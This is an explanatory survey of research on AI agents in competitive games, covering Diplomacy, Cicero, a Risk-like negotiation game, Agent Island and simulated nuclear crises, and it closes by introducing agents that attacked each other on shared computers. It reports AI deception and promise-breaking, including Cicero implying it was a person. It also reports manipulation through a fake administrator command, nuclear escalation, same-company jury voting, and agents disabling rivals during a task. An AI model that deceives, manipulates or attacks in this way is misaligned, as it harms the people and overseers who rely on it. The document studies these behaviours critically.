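Training gives an agent a huge number of chances to learn from failed attacks and broken alliances. In Gathering, agents had 40 million steps to learn that firing increased their reward. An agent facing a new rival outside a game may have only one chance, so its behaviour will depend on what it learned in other situations.

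## Experiments in the board game Diplomacy

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players can attack one another but rarely make much progress without one another's help. Each controls a European power on the eve of the First World War. The map has 34 supply centres, and a player wins by capturing 18 of them. A power can keep one army or fleet for each centre it owns, so the game ends at about the point where one player can have more units than all its rivals combined.

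Each game year has a spring and an autumn turn. In each turn, the players first negotiate, usually in private pairs, then write an order for each of their units and reveal all the orders at the same time. In winter, players who have gained centres may build new units, and those who have lost centres must remove some. A successful attacker therefore gets stronger, unlike the winner of a fight in a truel.

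The rules of Diplomacy don't force players to keep the promises they make in negotiations. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) adds that players who coordinate against others have to do so in secret.

### Why an attack needs a partner

All units are equally strong, and an attack succeeds only if it is stronger than the defence. Suppose Italy has an army in Venice and wants to take Trieste, where Austria has a fleet. If Italy attacks alone, the strengths are one against one and neither unit moves. But a German army in nearby Tyrolia can support the attack instead of moving. The strengths are then two against one, and Italy takes Trieste.

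Austria can respond with support from a partner or from a second unit of its own. If its army in Vienna supports the fleet, the attack fails because the strengths are two against two. Italy could then ask Russia to attack Vienna from Galicia, because a unit attacked from elsewhere can't give support.

Germany gains no territory from helping, so it needs another reason, such as a promise of Italian support next turn. Italy takes a risk too. If Germany secretly supports Austria instead, Italy finds out only when everyone reveals their orders. And if the attack succeeds, Italy's army leaves Venice empty and next to a German army.

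In Gunboat, or no-press, Diplomacy, players can't send messages and have to read one another's intentions from their moves. In *AI Finds A Way*, a player named Zijlstra describes a Gunboat game against Diplodocus, an agent that Meta introduced in 2022. Diplodocus, playing Italy, moved early into one of Zijlstra's Austrian home centres. Gunboat players would often treat that as an act of war, but Diplodocus ended the game in an extremely strong position.

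### Programs that sign contracts

In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) measured how much agreements help in Diplomacy. They started with agents that had learned no-press play by imitating human games and then by reinforcement learning. These agents could estimate every player's chance of winning from any position. Kramár and colleagues added one of two negotiation procedures without changing the agents' playing skill.

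In the first, called Mutual Proposal, the only contract a pair of players can make is peace for the next turn. If both propose it, neither may move against the other's units or centres that turn, or help anyone else to do so.

In the second protocol, Propose-Choose, a contract fixes every order that both players will give next turn. Each player may propose one contract to each rival, and then chooses one of those it has proposed or received. Two players have a deal only if they choose the same contract. An agent that asks for too much is likely to lose its partner to a better offer.

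The agents judge a contract by simulating the next turn with and without it. They look for the contract with the largest product of the two players' gains, a rule known as the Nash bargaining solution. Suppose one contract would raise the first player's chance of winning by 8 percentage points and the second's by 1, while another would raise them by 4 and 3. The first contract adds more in total, but its product is 8 and the other's is 12, so the agents prefer the second contract, which splits the gains more evenly.

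When the game enforced contracts, as in one version of Gifting, agents that could negotiate won up to 2.49 times as often as those that couldn't. With simple peace contracts, negotiating agents won up to 56% more often. The advantage grew with the number of negotiating players. Since each game has only one prize, these gains meant fewer wins for the players that couldn't negotiate.

### Programs that break them

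Kramár and colleagues then stopped enforcing the contracts. A Simple Deviator signs a contract and then plays as if it had never signed. A Conditional Deviator assumes that its partner will keep the contract and looks for the best reply, which may be to break it. In the Trieste example, it could plan its moves assuming that Italy's army will leave Venice.

Even Simple Deviators beat agents that always honoured their contracts, and Conditional Deviators won two to three times as often as those agents. The honest agents had no defence because they kept signing contracts with players who had cheated them.

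Kramár and colleagues tried two defences. Binary Negotiators refuse to deal with a cheat for the rest of the game. Sanctioning Agents go further by choosing the move with the highest value of

own chance of winning − *α* × the cheat's chance of winning,

where *α* sets how much they care about punishment. Kramár and colleagues used *α* = 1. Suppose one move would give the agent a 20% chance and the cheat 15%, while another would give them 17% and 8%. The second has the higher value, 9 instead of 5, so the agent gives up 3 percentage points of its own chance to take 7 from the cheat.

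Refusing to deal with agents that broke agreements reduced their advantage and sometimes removed it. Punishing them worked better. When most players were Sanctioning Agents, Conditional Deviators won less often than Sanctioning Agents did.

Kramár and colleagues also built a Learned Deviator, which keeps its contracts until the immediate gain from cheating is large enough and the other players are too weak to retaliate effectively. They tuned both thresholds so that the agent would win as often as possible against six Sanctioning Agents. Under Mutual Proposal, the best version kept 99.8% of its contracts and won only 1.7% more often than its opponents. Under Propose-Choose, it kept 99.7% and won only 1.0% more often.

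In the games where the Learned Deviator cheated under Mutual Proposal, it did so on turn 82 of 101 on average. It won 53% of those games, but this doesn't show how much cheating helped, because the agent cheated only when its position was already favourable.

The Learned Deviator almost always kept its contracts, but this is poor evidence of honesty. It would break a contract whenever its two thresholds were met, and its opponents made cheating a bad choice for most of the game.

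That protection may not last if the punishers can learn too. Kramár and colleagues found that a population of Sanctioning Agents was only close to an equilibrium, because its members could gain by cheating or by free-riding on the others' punishment. They suggest that playing repeated games against the same opponents might help.

### How Cicero joined planning to conversation

The agents of Kramár and colleagues could exchange only formal contracts. In the same year, Meta presented Cicero, which negotiated with people in ordinary English. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes how Cicero connects a language model with 2.7 billion parameters to a separate planning program.

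The language model learned from more than 40,000 online games with messages. With that training alone, it would have imitated human conversation regardless of whether its proposals were useful. Bakhtin and colleagues therefore made it base its messages on an "intent", a set of planned orders for Cicero and the player it was talking to. If the intent has Cicero moving into Bulgaria with the other player's support, the model might write a message requesting that support.

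Each turn works as follows:

1. Cicero predicts every player's orders from the board and from its conversations.
2. It plans its own orders in response.
3. It picks plausible orders for its conversation partner that would be good for Cicero.
4. The language model writes a message that fits both sets of orders.
5. Filters remove messages that are nonsensical, contradict the plan or would probably hurt Cicero's position.

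Cicero repeats this whenever it sends or receives a message, and it finally plays its latest plan.

The predictions have to fit human players, who don't always choose the strongest move. Bakhtin and colleagues had found that an agent trained only against itself could be superhuman in two-player versions of Diplomacy and still do badly among several people, because it had not learned what human allies expect. Cicero's planner therefore assumes that each player tries to maximise

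expected result − *λ* × distance from typical human play,

where *λ* sets how closely the player follows human habits. The distance, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the player's probabilities for its moves differ from those of an imitator of human play. Messages affect the plan because they change what the imitator expects a person to do.

In one example, Cicero, playing France, offered England a truce, and its next move depended on the reply. If England agreed, Cicero began to withdraw. If England refused, Cicero predicted that England would attack and attacked first. If England said it would withdraw only if France emptied two valuable positions, Cicero kept its armies in both.

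Cicero played 40 games in an online league against opponents who had not been told that it was an AI. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 opponents. An equal split among seven players would give each about 14%. Cicero ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. The league allowed only five minutes for each round of negotiation, which may have helped hide Cicero's mistakes.

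### Tactics or cooperation?

These results don't separate good negotiation from good planning. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the two by running 180 games between copies of Cicero. In each game, three copies could send messages and four could not. Depending on the game, the three exchanged full English messages, only the parts about game moves, or random messages from old games.

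The type of message made little difference. Messages about moves only, the best type, added an estimated 0.2 supply centres compared with random messages, and the uncertainty range included zero. Playing France instead of Russia, the median power, added 2.8 supply centres.

Kramár and colleagues, by contrast, found large gains from negotiation. One likely reason for the difference is that their contracts were binding, so each agent could count on its partner's orders. Cicero's messages changed only what the other copies expected, and those copies could still do something else.

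Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran 24 games in which Cicero played against two to four people, who knew that at least one opponent was a computer. Cicero won 20 of the games. Its advantage varied by power. People playing Austria finished with an average of 1.0 centre and Cicero with 7.9, but people playing Italy averaged 3.9 and Cicero 4.1.

Before each negotiation, people recorded the orders they planned to give. Wongkamjan and colleagues counted a persuasion attempt as successful if the other player adopted a suggested move that they had not originally planned. People succeeded in 21.1% of their attempts to persuade other people, while Cicero succeeded in 10.9%. Cicero still won most of the games, which supports the view that it won mainly through tactics.

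The persuasion figures leave out some forms of cooperation, such as any trust that a long conversation might build without changing a particular order. The human players also knew they might be talking to a machine, which could have made them less willing to follow Cicero's suggestions.

### Was Cicero honest?

Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that they had made Cicero's dialogue "largely honest and helpful" to the players it spoke to. Mike Lewis, one of the researchers, went further, claiming that Cicero would never intentionally backstab an ally. *AI Deception* (2023), a survey of deception by AI systems, disputes both claims. Citing game transcripts, it reports that Cicero planned deceptions in advance, broke deals and betrayed allies that were no longer useful. When a player in one game asked where Cicero had been, its answer implied that it was a person with a girlfriend.

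Cicero's design supports a limited claim that it was honest. Its messages about the current turn were based on the orders it planned to give, and a filter removed many messages that contradicted those orders. Wongkamjan and colleagues also found that Cicero broke commitments less often than people did. It broke a commitment in 0.76% of its messages to people, while people did so in 1.5% of their messages to one another and 1.2% of their messages to Cicero.

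These rates are uncertain because only about half of the broken commitments that the automatic detector flagged were real. The detector also looked for promised moves, so it missed cases such as a player offering a general alliance without meaning to keep it.

Cicero's design also left several ways for it to mislead people. In a test, the filter caught only 65% of messages that contradicted the plan. Cicero could change its plan after making a promise without warning the other player. For later turns, the intents behind its messages came from a model that imitated human players, not from Cicero's own planner, so a promise about next year could sound sincere without matching any plan. Basing messages on planned orders could not prevent the story about the girlfriend, which had nothing to do with orders.

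The evidence suggests that Cicero usually described its current plan truthfully, but that its promises did not commit it to anything. The claim that it would never intentionally backstab is therefore too strong.

Human players marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. They were poor at detecting lies, and correctly identified only five in 2,276 messages between people. By their own account, they also lied more to Cicero, in about 5% of their messages to it compared with 2% of those to other people. Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that the players believed Cicero did not hold grudges. If so, Cicero lacked the deterrent that protected the Sanctioning Agents.

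### Welfare Diplomacy

Betrayal is hard to avoid in standard Diplomacy because only one player can win outright. In *Welfare Diplomacy* (2023), Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues changed the scoring to see how language models would play if everyone could do well. Every winter, each power earns one point for each centre it owns beyond its number of units. The game ends after a fixed number of years, and each player tries to maximise its own points, regardless of who has the most.

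A power with six centres and six units earns no points that year. If it disbands four units, it earns four points, but its centres are then easier to capture. A captured centre can earn its new owner a point every year, so powers still have a motive to attack under the new rules.

Mukobi and colleagues proved that peace can be an equilibrium in a simplified version of Diplomacy with at least six players. Each player occupies one neutral centre, and then all disband their units in the same winter. If one player breaks the arrangement, the others rebuild their units and take enough of that player's centres to make the attack unprofitable. Players all earn more if they disarm earlier, but they must then be able to organise punishment for longer.

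The one exception is when the players disarm exactly two years before the end, because a player who cheats can then seize undefended centres before the others have time to retaliate.

A peaceful group may still disagree about who gets what. When Mukobi and colleagues placed two players next to the same neutral centre, they found two efficient equilibria, one favouring each player. If the players can't settle on one, both may lose.

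The experiments used language models available in 2023, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, without special training. Games lasted ten game years, with five runs of each setup. Mukobi and colleagues scored each group by multiplying its members' average yearly points. The product is zero if even one player gets nothing, so a group can't score well by enriching six players at the expense of the seventh.

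GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 did better on this measure than random play, and most of the agents achieved high welfare by disarming together. They also stole fewer centres from one another than similar agents did in standard Diplomacy. Agents therefore conquered less under the changed scoring, as the comparison between attack and peace would predict.

But when Mukobi and colleagues added one or two exploiters, agents designed to take advantage of the others, most of the peaceful agents were highly exploitable. In the equilibrium they had proved, a player disarms because the others can punish an attack, but the language models often disarmed without being able to punish one. The group's welfare also fell when GPT-4 played every power as an exploiter.

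### Language models without special training

*Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) presents software that lets almost any language model play the standard game, in which players exchange messages. The software describes the board in text, lists legal moves and stores a private diary for each player. After every negotiation, each model rates its rivals on a five-step scale from enemy to ally.

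In the main test, each model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a model with 24 billion parameters. Scores combined survival, supply centres and a bonus for winning early. OpenAI's o3 had the highest average, 41.2, followed by Kimi-K2 with 40.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with 39.5. Several of these differences were smaller than the uncertainty in the scores.

To see which models kept their word, Duffy and colleagues used GPT-4o to identify promises and compare them with the orders that followed. They did this for four models, with eight games each. The percentages show how often each model broke each kind of promise:

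| Model | Not to attack, or to protect | To stay out of a conflict | To attack together | To support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19% | 10% | 60% | 66% |
| Mistral-Small | 29% | 23% | 78% | 76% |
| Qwen3 | 34% | 25% | 62% | 74% |
| Kimi-K2 | 49% | 30% | 62% | 72% |

Of the four models, Gemini 2.5 Flash broke the smallest share of its promises (35%) and Kimi-K2 broke the largest (51%). Only a little of this difference arose because Kimi-K2 made more promises of joint attacks, which all four models usually broke. If Kimi-K2 had made the same mix of promises as Gemini 2.5 Flash, it would still have broken about 48%.

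Duffy and colleagues think the models broke the promises that would most have limited their freedom, but part of the pattern may have a simpler explanation. A model can keep a promise not to attack by doing nothing, and many of the models ordered their units to stay put more than half the time. To keep a promise of support, a model has to write a complicated order correctly. The models often failed to do so, so some of the apparent betrayals may have been mistakes. The broken promises not to attack are better evidence of betrayal, and Kimi-K2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash differ most on those.

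Friendship may also have lowered some models' scores. Despite its large armies, o3 stayed on good terms with other players. It outscored Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points when players could not exchange messages but by only 0.65 points when they could, and the smaller lead could easily be chance. Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3 was reluctant to take territory from players it had befriended.

As most models gained centres in these games, they increasingly rated everyone else as an enemy, while the others' ratings of them stayed closer to neutral. The theory of balancing predicts instead that weaker players will turn against a leader. The weaker players' more neutral ratings may have made it easier for a strong player to keep growing, although these ratings don't show whether they coordinated their orders against it.

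### How prompts changed aggression

The standard instructions already told models to seek world domination and expand aggressively. Duffy and colleagues wrote three stronger sets. The first told models to put their own attacks first, the second encouraged risk, and the third described units as "conquistadors, not castle guards". Under the original instructions, Mistral-Small ordered its units to stay put 58.9% of the time. The three new sets reduced this to 45.8%, 40.8% and 24.1%.

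The third set also made Devstral-Small much more successful. As France, it won nine games out of ten instead of three and captured almost twice as many centres. But the new prompts included extra examples of how to write support orders as well as more aggressive language. Some of the improvement may have come from those examples, so the experiment doesn't show how much aggression alone helped. It does show that the same model can look passive or warlike depending on its instructions.

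Messages could also weaken an alliance. Duffy and colleagues set up a position in which all six other powers, played by Mistral-Small, regarded Turkey as an enemy. The model playing Turkey had one round of negotiation to change their minds. Lies and sincere apologies worked much better than appeals to reason, empathy or fairness. A fake administrator's command telling the recipient to obey Turkey produced the largest shifts. An alliance of language models may therefore fail because its members are easy to manipulate, even when staying together is in their interest. However, the experiment tested only one model as the target and measured ratings rather than later attacks.

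Duffy and colleagues also describe two games in which Kimi-K2 behaved very differently. As France, it threatened a weaker model playing Italy and demanded that Italy pull back its armies. Italy complied, and Kimi-K2 invaded anyway. As Turkey, Kimi-K2 gave up Constantinople, which it could have defended, when o3, playing Russia, demanded the city in return for a ceasefire. Russia continued its attack and eliminated Turkey by the autumn of 1905.

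In both games, the concession made the attacker's promise less reliable, as with the fortress in the earlier bargaining example. Duffy and colleagues conclude that Kimi-K2 bullies weak models and gives in to strong ones. Two selected games are weak evidence for this, especially since Kimi-K2 played different countries in different positions. Replaying the same position and changing only the opponent would be a better test.

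## Language models in simulated conquest, elimination and war

Cicero won most of its Diplomacy games even though it persuaded people only about half as often as they persuaded one another, because Diplomacy heavily rewards tactical skill. In 2026, researchers tested language models in contests with a simpler board or no board, where success should depend more on how players deal with their rivals.

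### A conquest game with private deals

*Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a game based on the world-conquest board game Risk. Four players fight over 12 territories. Ten of these make up four regions, one in each corner of the map, and the other two are chokepoints that control diagonal movement. Each player's secret goal is to control one pair of diagonally opposite regions, and the first to reach their goal wins. There are only two such pairs, so any two players want either the same regions or entirely different ones.

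On its turn, a player adds at least two troops to one of its territories and can then attack neighbouring territories, with dice rolls determining the result of each fight. It can also start one private conversation of up to eight messages and place up to two support troops in rivals' territories. Deals between players are not binding.

Support troops, like the chips in the Gifting game, are useful to the player who receives them but not to the giver. The giver loses nothing at first, but the recipient may later use its greater strength against the giver. Two players with different target regions could take turns helping each other against a common enemy, but each would have to trust the other to return the favour.

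Players see only the territories they own or border, so they may not know who the strongest player is or how close that player is to winning. This makes it harder to unite against the strongest player. Nobody can win without taking territory, so the game tests how agents choose partners and targets, not whether they would attack if they could also win peacefully.

The agents ran on six models: Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, GPT-5.2, GPT-4.1 Mini, and Grok 4.1 Fast with and without reasoning. Google, OpenAI and xAI have since announced newer models. O'Neill and colleagues assigned the six models to players at random and used their average results as a baseline, which they call the reference agents. They then changed one player's options or instructions and replayed the games from the same 162 starting positions.

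| Change to one player | Win rate | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| None (reference agents) | 22.2% | |
| No negotiation | 12.3% | 0.013 |
| Told to keep to one partner | 16.7% | 0.10 |
| Told to bargain harder | 30.9% | 0.024 |
| Told to ask for support troops | 30.9% | 0.041 |
| Told to deceive when necessary | 32.7% | 0.017 |

The *p*-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the change had no effect. Four equally good players would each win 25% of the time, so the reference agents' 22.2% is about what one would expect.

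The player that could not negotiate faced three rivals who could. Its low win rate therefore shows the harm of being left out of everyone's deals, but is little evidence of whether negotiation helps players in general. If nobody could negotiate, the average win rate would still be about 25%.

The agent that bargained harder accepted fewer offers outright, and the share of its deals that closed without a counteroffer fell from 68.5% to 51.5%. It still reached a deal in 95% of its negotiations, and its rivals usually accepted worse terms instead of walking away.

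Instructing the agent to deceive raised the share of negotiations in which it misled its partner from 21% to 83%, but the share of agreements it kept fell only from 70.6% to 62.2%. The prompt told the agent to convince others that actions benefiting it were also in their interest, which an agent can do without breaking a promise.

These gains are less certain than they appear from the individual *p*-values, because O'Neill and colleagues tested five changes. None of the results has a *p*-value below 0.01, the threshold under a strict correction for five tests.

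The gains also depend on the other players behaving as before. If all four became more deceptive, they couldn't all win more often, and they might stop believing one another. In Diplomacy, Kramár and colleagues' agents gained from breaking contracts until their partners began to punish them.

In one game that O'Neill and colleagues describe, a player called Yellow hid from Blue that their goals conflicted. Yellow allied with both Blue and Green, then persuaded Blue to attack Green. After Blue betrayed Yellow, Yellow pretended to forgive Blue, accepted its support, and then betrayed Blue to win on turn 17.

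The reference agents misled their partners in about a fifth of negotiations without being told to. O'Neill and colleagues see this as a safety problem because a harmless-looking game drew out deception that they say a model would refuse if asked for it directly. But the game permits lying, much as poker permits bluffing, and the agents were told in their prompt that deals were not binding. Their deception is therefore weak evidence of how they would treat people who expect honesty.

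### How people played the same game

O'Neill and colleagues also recruited 40 students and faculty members from their university. The participants played 82 games, each with one person against three AI agents, and won 41.5% of them. From the same starting positions, the reference agents won 22.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro won 44.6%. The difference between people and Gemini 3.1 Pro could easily be due to chance.

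| | People | Reference agents | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiations that led to a deal | 73.5% or 83.5% | 94.0% | 96.0% |
| Deals accepted without a counteroffer | 56.3% | 67.6% | 79.8% |
| Promises of support given, per deal | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Promises of support received, per deal | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Agreements kept | 65.4% | 70.2% | 77.7% |

People reached a deal 73.5% of the time according to the paper's introduction and detailed results table, but 83.5% according to its main discussion of the results. With either figure, people walked away from negotiations more often than the agents did.

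The paper's summary describes people as significantly less reliable partners than language-model agents. The data support this only for Gemini 3.1 Pro (*p* = 0.0006). The difference between people and the reference agents could be due to chance (*p* = 0.43).

People rarely promised support but often obtained it, which inspired the instruction to ask for support troops. But Gemini 3.1 Pro won about as often as people did while promising almost twice as much support as its rivals promised to it.

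People and Gemini 3.1 Pro were also more likely than the reference agents to both negotiate with and attack the same rival. This flexibility may have helped them, because a useful partner in one turn could be the main obstacle to victory a few turns later.

### When eliminated players choose the winner

In most of the games so far, an eliminated player has no further influence. *Agent Island* (Murphy, 2026) tests models in a game where eliminated players choose the winner, as in the television show *Survivor*. Seven models play under anonymous labels. In each round, players hold private conversations, make public speeches and then secretly vote to eliminate someone. After five rounds, the five eliminated players vote for one of the remaining two to win.

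An attack in this game removes a rival and adds a member to the jury. A finalist needs three of the five jurors' votes, so a player that reaches the final by betraying its partners may lose to a less ruthless finalist. The rules require an elimination in every round, so voting against another player does not show that a model is aggressive.

One published game also shows how an alliance can break up after it has removed everyone else. When five players were left, one had agreed with each of two others not to vote against each other. A fourth player accused two of the three of coordinating because they had used nearly identical phrases in their speeches. All three voted to eliminate the accuser and cited the accusation as a reason. After the next round, only those three were left, and two of them voted out the third.

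This is what the theory of self-enforcing coalitions predicts for three exactly equal players, any two of whom can safely remove the third. A single game can't show how often models play this way.

### Rating players against different opponents

Murphy ran 999 games with 49 models. Since opponents changed from game to game, a raw win rate could reward a model for meeting weak ones. Murphy therefore used the Plackett–Luce model, which gives each player *i* a skill *λᵢ* and assumes that

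chance that *i* wins = *λᵢ* / sum of the skills of everyone in the game.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest estimated skill, at 5.64, followed by GPT-5.2 at 3.10 and GPT-5.3-codex at 2.86. Against six opponents with a skill of 1, GPT-5.5 would win 5.64 / 11.64 = 48% of the time. It won 68 of its 152 games, or 45%, while an average player would win 14%. OpenAI has since released newer models.

O'Neill and colleagues used a version of the same formula to rate their players. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest estimated strength, but GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning were close enough that their order could be due to chance. In Agent Island, GPT-5.2 came second and Gemini 3.1 Pro was outside the top ten, so skill in one of these games may not carry over to the other.

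The formula also assumes that adding a third player doesn't change the ratio between two players' chances. This assumption can fail badly, as it does in the truel. In the example where the weakest player passes, the weakest wins 25 times in 63 and the strongest 14 times. Ratings based on those results would predict that the weakest wins 25 / 39 = 64% of duels against the strongest, but it wins only a third of them even when it shoots first.

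Murphy found evidence of a similar problem in Agent Island. When the two finalists came from different companies, jurors were 8.3 percentage points more likely to vote for a finalist from their own company. A juror otherwise equally likely to choose either finalist would vote for its own company's finalist about 58% of the time.

The preference was strongest for OpenAI's models, at 15.7 points. The estimates for Google, xAI and Anthropic were 10.4, 7.5 and 3.7 points, but none of these three was clearly different from zero. OpenAI's models may therefore have been rated highly partly because other OpenAI models were on the jury.

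The players' labels did not reveal who had made each player. Jurors may simply have preferred arguments that resembled their own. If so, copies of one model, or related models, could end up on the same side without agreeing to cooperate.

Murphy points out that the models received no explicit reward for winning and might behave differently if more were at stake.

### Nuclear crises between two models

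In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) placed language models in simulated military and diplomatic crises. OODA Loop's *The AI doomsday machine is closer to reality than you think* lists the models as GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4-Base, Claude 2 and Llama-2 Chat, all now long out of date.

Futurism's *Drop 'Em If You Got 'Em* reports that all five models escalated as far as recommending nuclear weapons. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes the same results more cautiously, reporting that several models tended to escalate in simplified scenarios.

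Payne, of King's College London, studied longer crises with newer models. The study consisted of 21 games between two rival nuclear states, each led by Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played itself once. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have released successors to all three models.

In each turn, both sides choose simultaneously from 30 options, which range from complete surrender to full nuclear war. Each option has a number that is hidden from the models. A limited strike with a tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapon is worth 450, a threat to destroy major cities 850, and an all-out nuclear attack on cities 1,000. The side that picks the higher number gains territory in proportion to the difference, and a side that gets five points ahead wins immediately.

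These rules reward escalation. In a game between two copies of Claude Sonnet 4, one copy was 3.95 points behind on turn 5. On turn 7, it threatened its rival's cities while the rival made a lesser nuclear threat. The gap of 500 between their choices helped the trailing copy win a game it had nearly lost.

The rules also make it useful to fire a nuclear weapon, because until one side crosses the threshold of 450, a threat against cities gains only as much territory as a lesser threat of 350. A model could learn some of this during play from how territory changed after each turn.

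Each crisis had two players. In one scenario, the prompt described three allies who would reconsider their commitments if the model looked weak, but no model played these allies, and they could not join the war. Escalation therefore could not drive a bystander into an opposing alliance. That risk is one of the main reasons a strong player might hold back in a game with three or more players. Payne lists crises with several parties as future work.

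### What the 95% figure measures

News reports gave different figures for how often the models turned to nuclear weapons. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reported nuclear use in 95% of the games. King's College London's press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), gave the same percentage for nuclear signals and threats. Belshaw's *It's so over* repeated Payne's statement that three quarters of the games reached threats of strategic nuclear attack.

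Payne's paper separates these levels:

| Highest level reached by either side | Share of the 21 games |
|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling or above | 100% |
| Tactical nuclear use (450) or above | 95% |
| Strategic nuclear threat (850) or above | 76% |

Both sides made nuclear signals in 95% of games, which may explain the wording of the press release. The figure of about 75% is for threats against cities, not nuclear attacks.

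Even the 95% figure for tactical nuclear use may be too high. Payne counts every choice at or above 450 as crossing the threshold for tactical use, but two of the five options above 450, at 850 and 950, are threats and preparations. Some games may therefore have been counted even though no one fired a nuclear weapon.

Full nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini 3 Flash chose it once. The other two cases resulted from a rule that simulated accidents by sometimes replacing a model's choice with a more extreme one. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one of these cases and several tactical strikes in the other.

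No model ever chose any of the eight options for making concessions, which Payne finds alarming. But conceding was a poor move under these rules, because it lost territory to any rival that picked a higher option, and the simulation contained no court, ally or later crisis in which a reputation for compromise might have helped.

### How deadlines changed GPT-5.2

Nine games had no deadline beyond a 40-turn limit, while the other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, although half of those ended in a knockout well before the deadline. This table shows each model's wins and losses against the other two:

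| Model | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 |

GPT-5.2 crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use in one of its six games without a deadline and in all eight games with a deadline. Payne suggests that training from human feedback had made it less likely to escalate, but that the prospect of certain defeat could overcome this effect. He acknowledges that nobody outside OpenAI can prove that training was the cause.

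A simpler explanation is that the deadline changed which choice was best. In one scenario, whoever held more territory on turn 15 won everything. GPT-5.2 was behind on that turn and reasoned that it would certainly lose unless it used nuclear weapons. It faced the same kind of choice as the player with 40 points in the earlier winner-take-all example.

The deadline games also had different stories. One prompt warned of an imminent nuclear attack and said that success required "decisive nuclear action". Another described the coming destruction of the model's government and told it to consider all options. Payne concedes that he can't fully separate the deadline's effect from the story's. A better test would replay the same story with and without a deadline.

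Still, GPT-5.2's record shows that judging a model by a single type of game can be misleading. Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros had earlier found OpenAI's models highly cooperative in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. An observer who saw only those results and the games without a deadline would not have expected GPT-5.2 to use nuclear weapons so often.

### False signals and undisclosed accidents

Each model also had to announce its intended action before acting. Claude Sonnet 4's action matched its announcement 84% of the time at low levels of escalation. When it chose an action between 200 and 500, it went further than it had announced 70% of the time. Payne interprets this as a deliberate strategy of building trust when little was at stake and exploiting it later.

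Payne's account is inconsistent about when the rival saw these announcements, which affects whether they could deceive it. In one place he describes them as a way to communicate within a turn, but elsewhere he writes that the rival sees them only on the next turn. If the second description is correct, a false announcement couldn't mislead the rival about the current move. It could only affect the announcer's reputation, because the rival would see afterwards that the announcement didn't match the move.

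The simulated accidents created a different problem of trust, because only the model whose choice had been changed knew it was an accident. Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games. The instructions suggested that models consider telling their rivals, but none did.

Staying silent about an accident may have been sensible. A model that had attacked on purpose could also claim an accident, so its rival would have little reason to believe the claim. The secret ally in the earlier bargaining example had the same problem. Rivals tended to mistake accidents for deliberate aggression.

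Threats seldom made the other side back down. The models issued 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that", and opponents de-escalated on the next turn after 27% of them. After actions at or above 450, opponents de-escalated 18% of the time according to the main text and 14% according to the appendix. A model that backed down would usually have lost territory, so these low rates may again reflect the rules more than any disposition of the models to stand firm.

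### Where the escalation comes from

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) say that nobody knows what causes AI escalation and that researchers should find out. They also ran a wargame with AI players in which two nuclear-armed nations faced a crisis over a long-standing border dispute.

The blogger thinkingaides argues in *Trigger-Happy AI?* that Payne's models were simply following the logic of a zero-sum game. The post also questions the choice of Claude Sonnet 4, because Anthropic had released its successor, Sonnet 4.5, months before the other two models came out.

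Different models behaved differently under the same rules, so the rules alone can't explain their behaviour. In the scenario with the watching allies, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash escalated to threatening cities, but two copies of GPT-5.2 played it for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. The model and the situation both matter, but 21 games are too few to measure how much each contributes.

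The text used to train the models may also affect their behavior. An article in War on the Rocks, a national-security publication, suggests that nuclear strategists may have a responsibility to consider how their writing could shape AI systems. Payne makes a related point about Cold War texts that treat tactical nuclear weapons as usable. Both suggestions are hard to test without training models on different collections of text.

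It is also unclear whether people would have been more restrained in the same game. Payne compares the models with real leaders, none of whom has used a nuclear weapon since 1945, but those leaders' decisions could have killed real people, and the models were only at risk of losing a game. A fairer comparison would have people play under the same rules.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared how national-security experts and language models responded to the same scenario, a crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne's summary, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and highly sensitive to how the scenario was framed. This is better evidence that models differ from people, although it comes from models available in 2024.

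Another source of error is adjudication, or deciding what happens as a result of the players' moves. *Thumb on the scale* (2026) proposes using practices from traditional wargaming to improve evaluations in which an AI model acts as the judge. This concern applies to *Cooperate to Compete*, where GPT-5.2 decided which agents had been deceptive and was one of the six models playing. A biased judge could distort the deception rates, but not the win rates, which the board determines.

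In Payne's simulated crises, a formula awarded territory to the side that escalated further, even when that side had threatened to destroy cities. A human umpire might have ruled that such a threat had brought other countries into the war or driven away the government's allies, which would have given the models a reason to hold back.

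## AI agents that can disable each other on shared computers

In the simulated wars, attacking was one of the allowed moves. Anthropic's researchers instead gave AI agents an ordinary programming job on shared computers. Nobody told the agents that they had rivals, but they attacked one another.

### Three agents with conflicting orders

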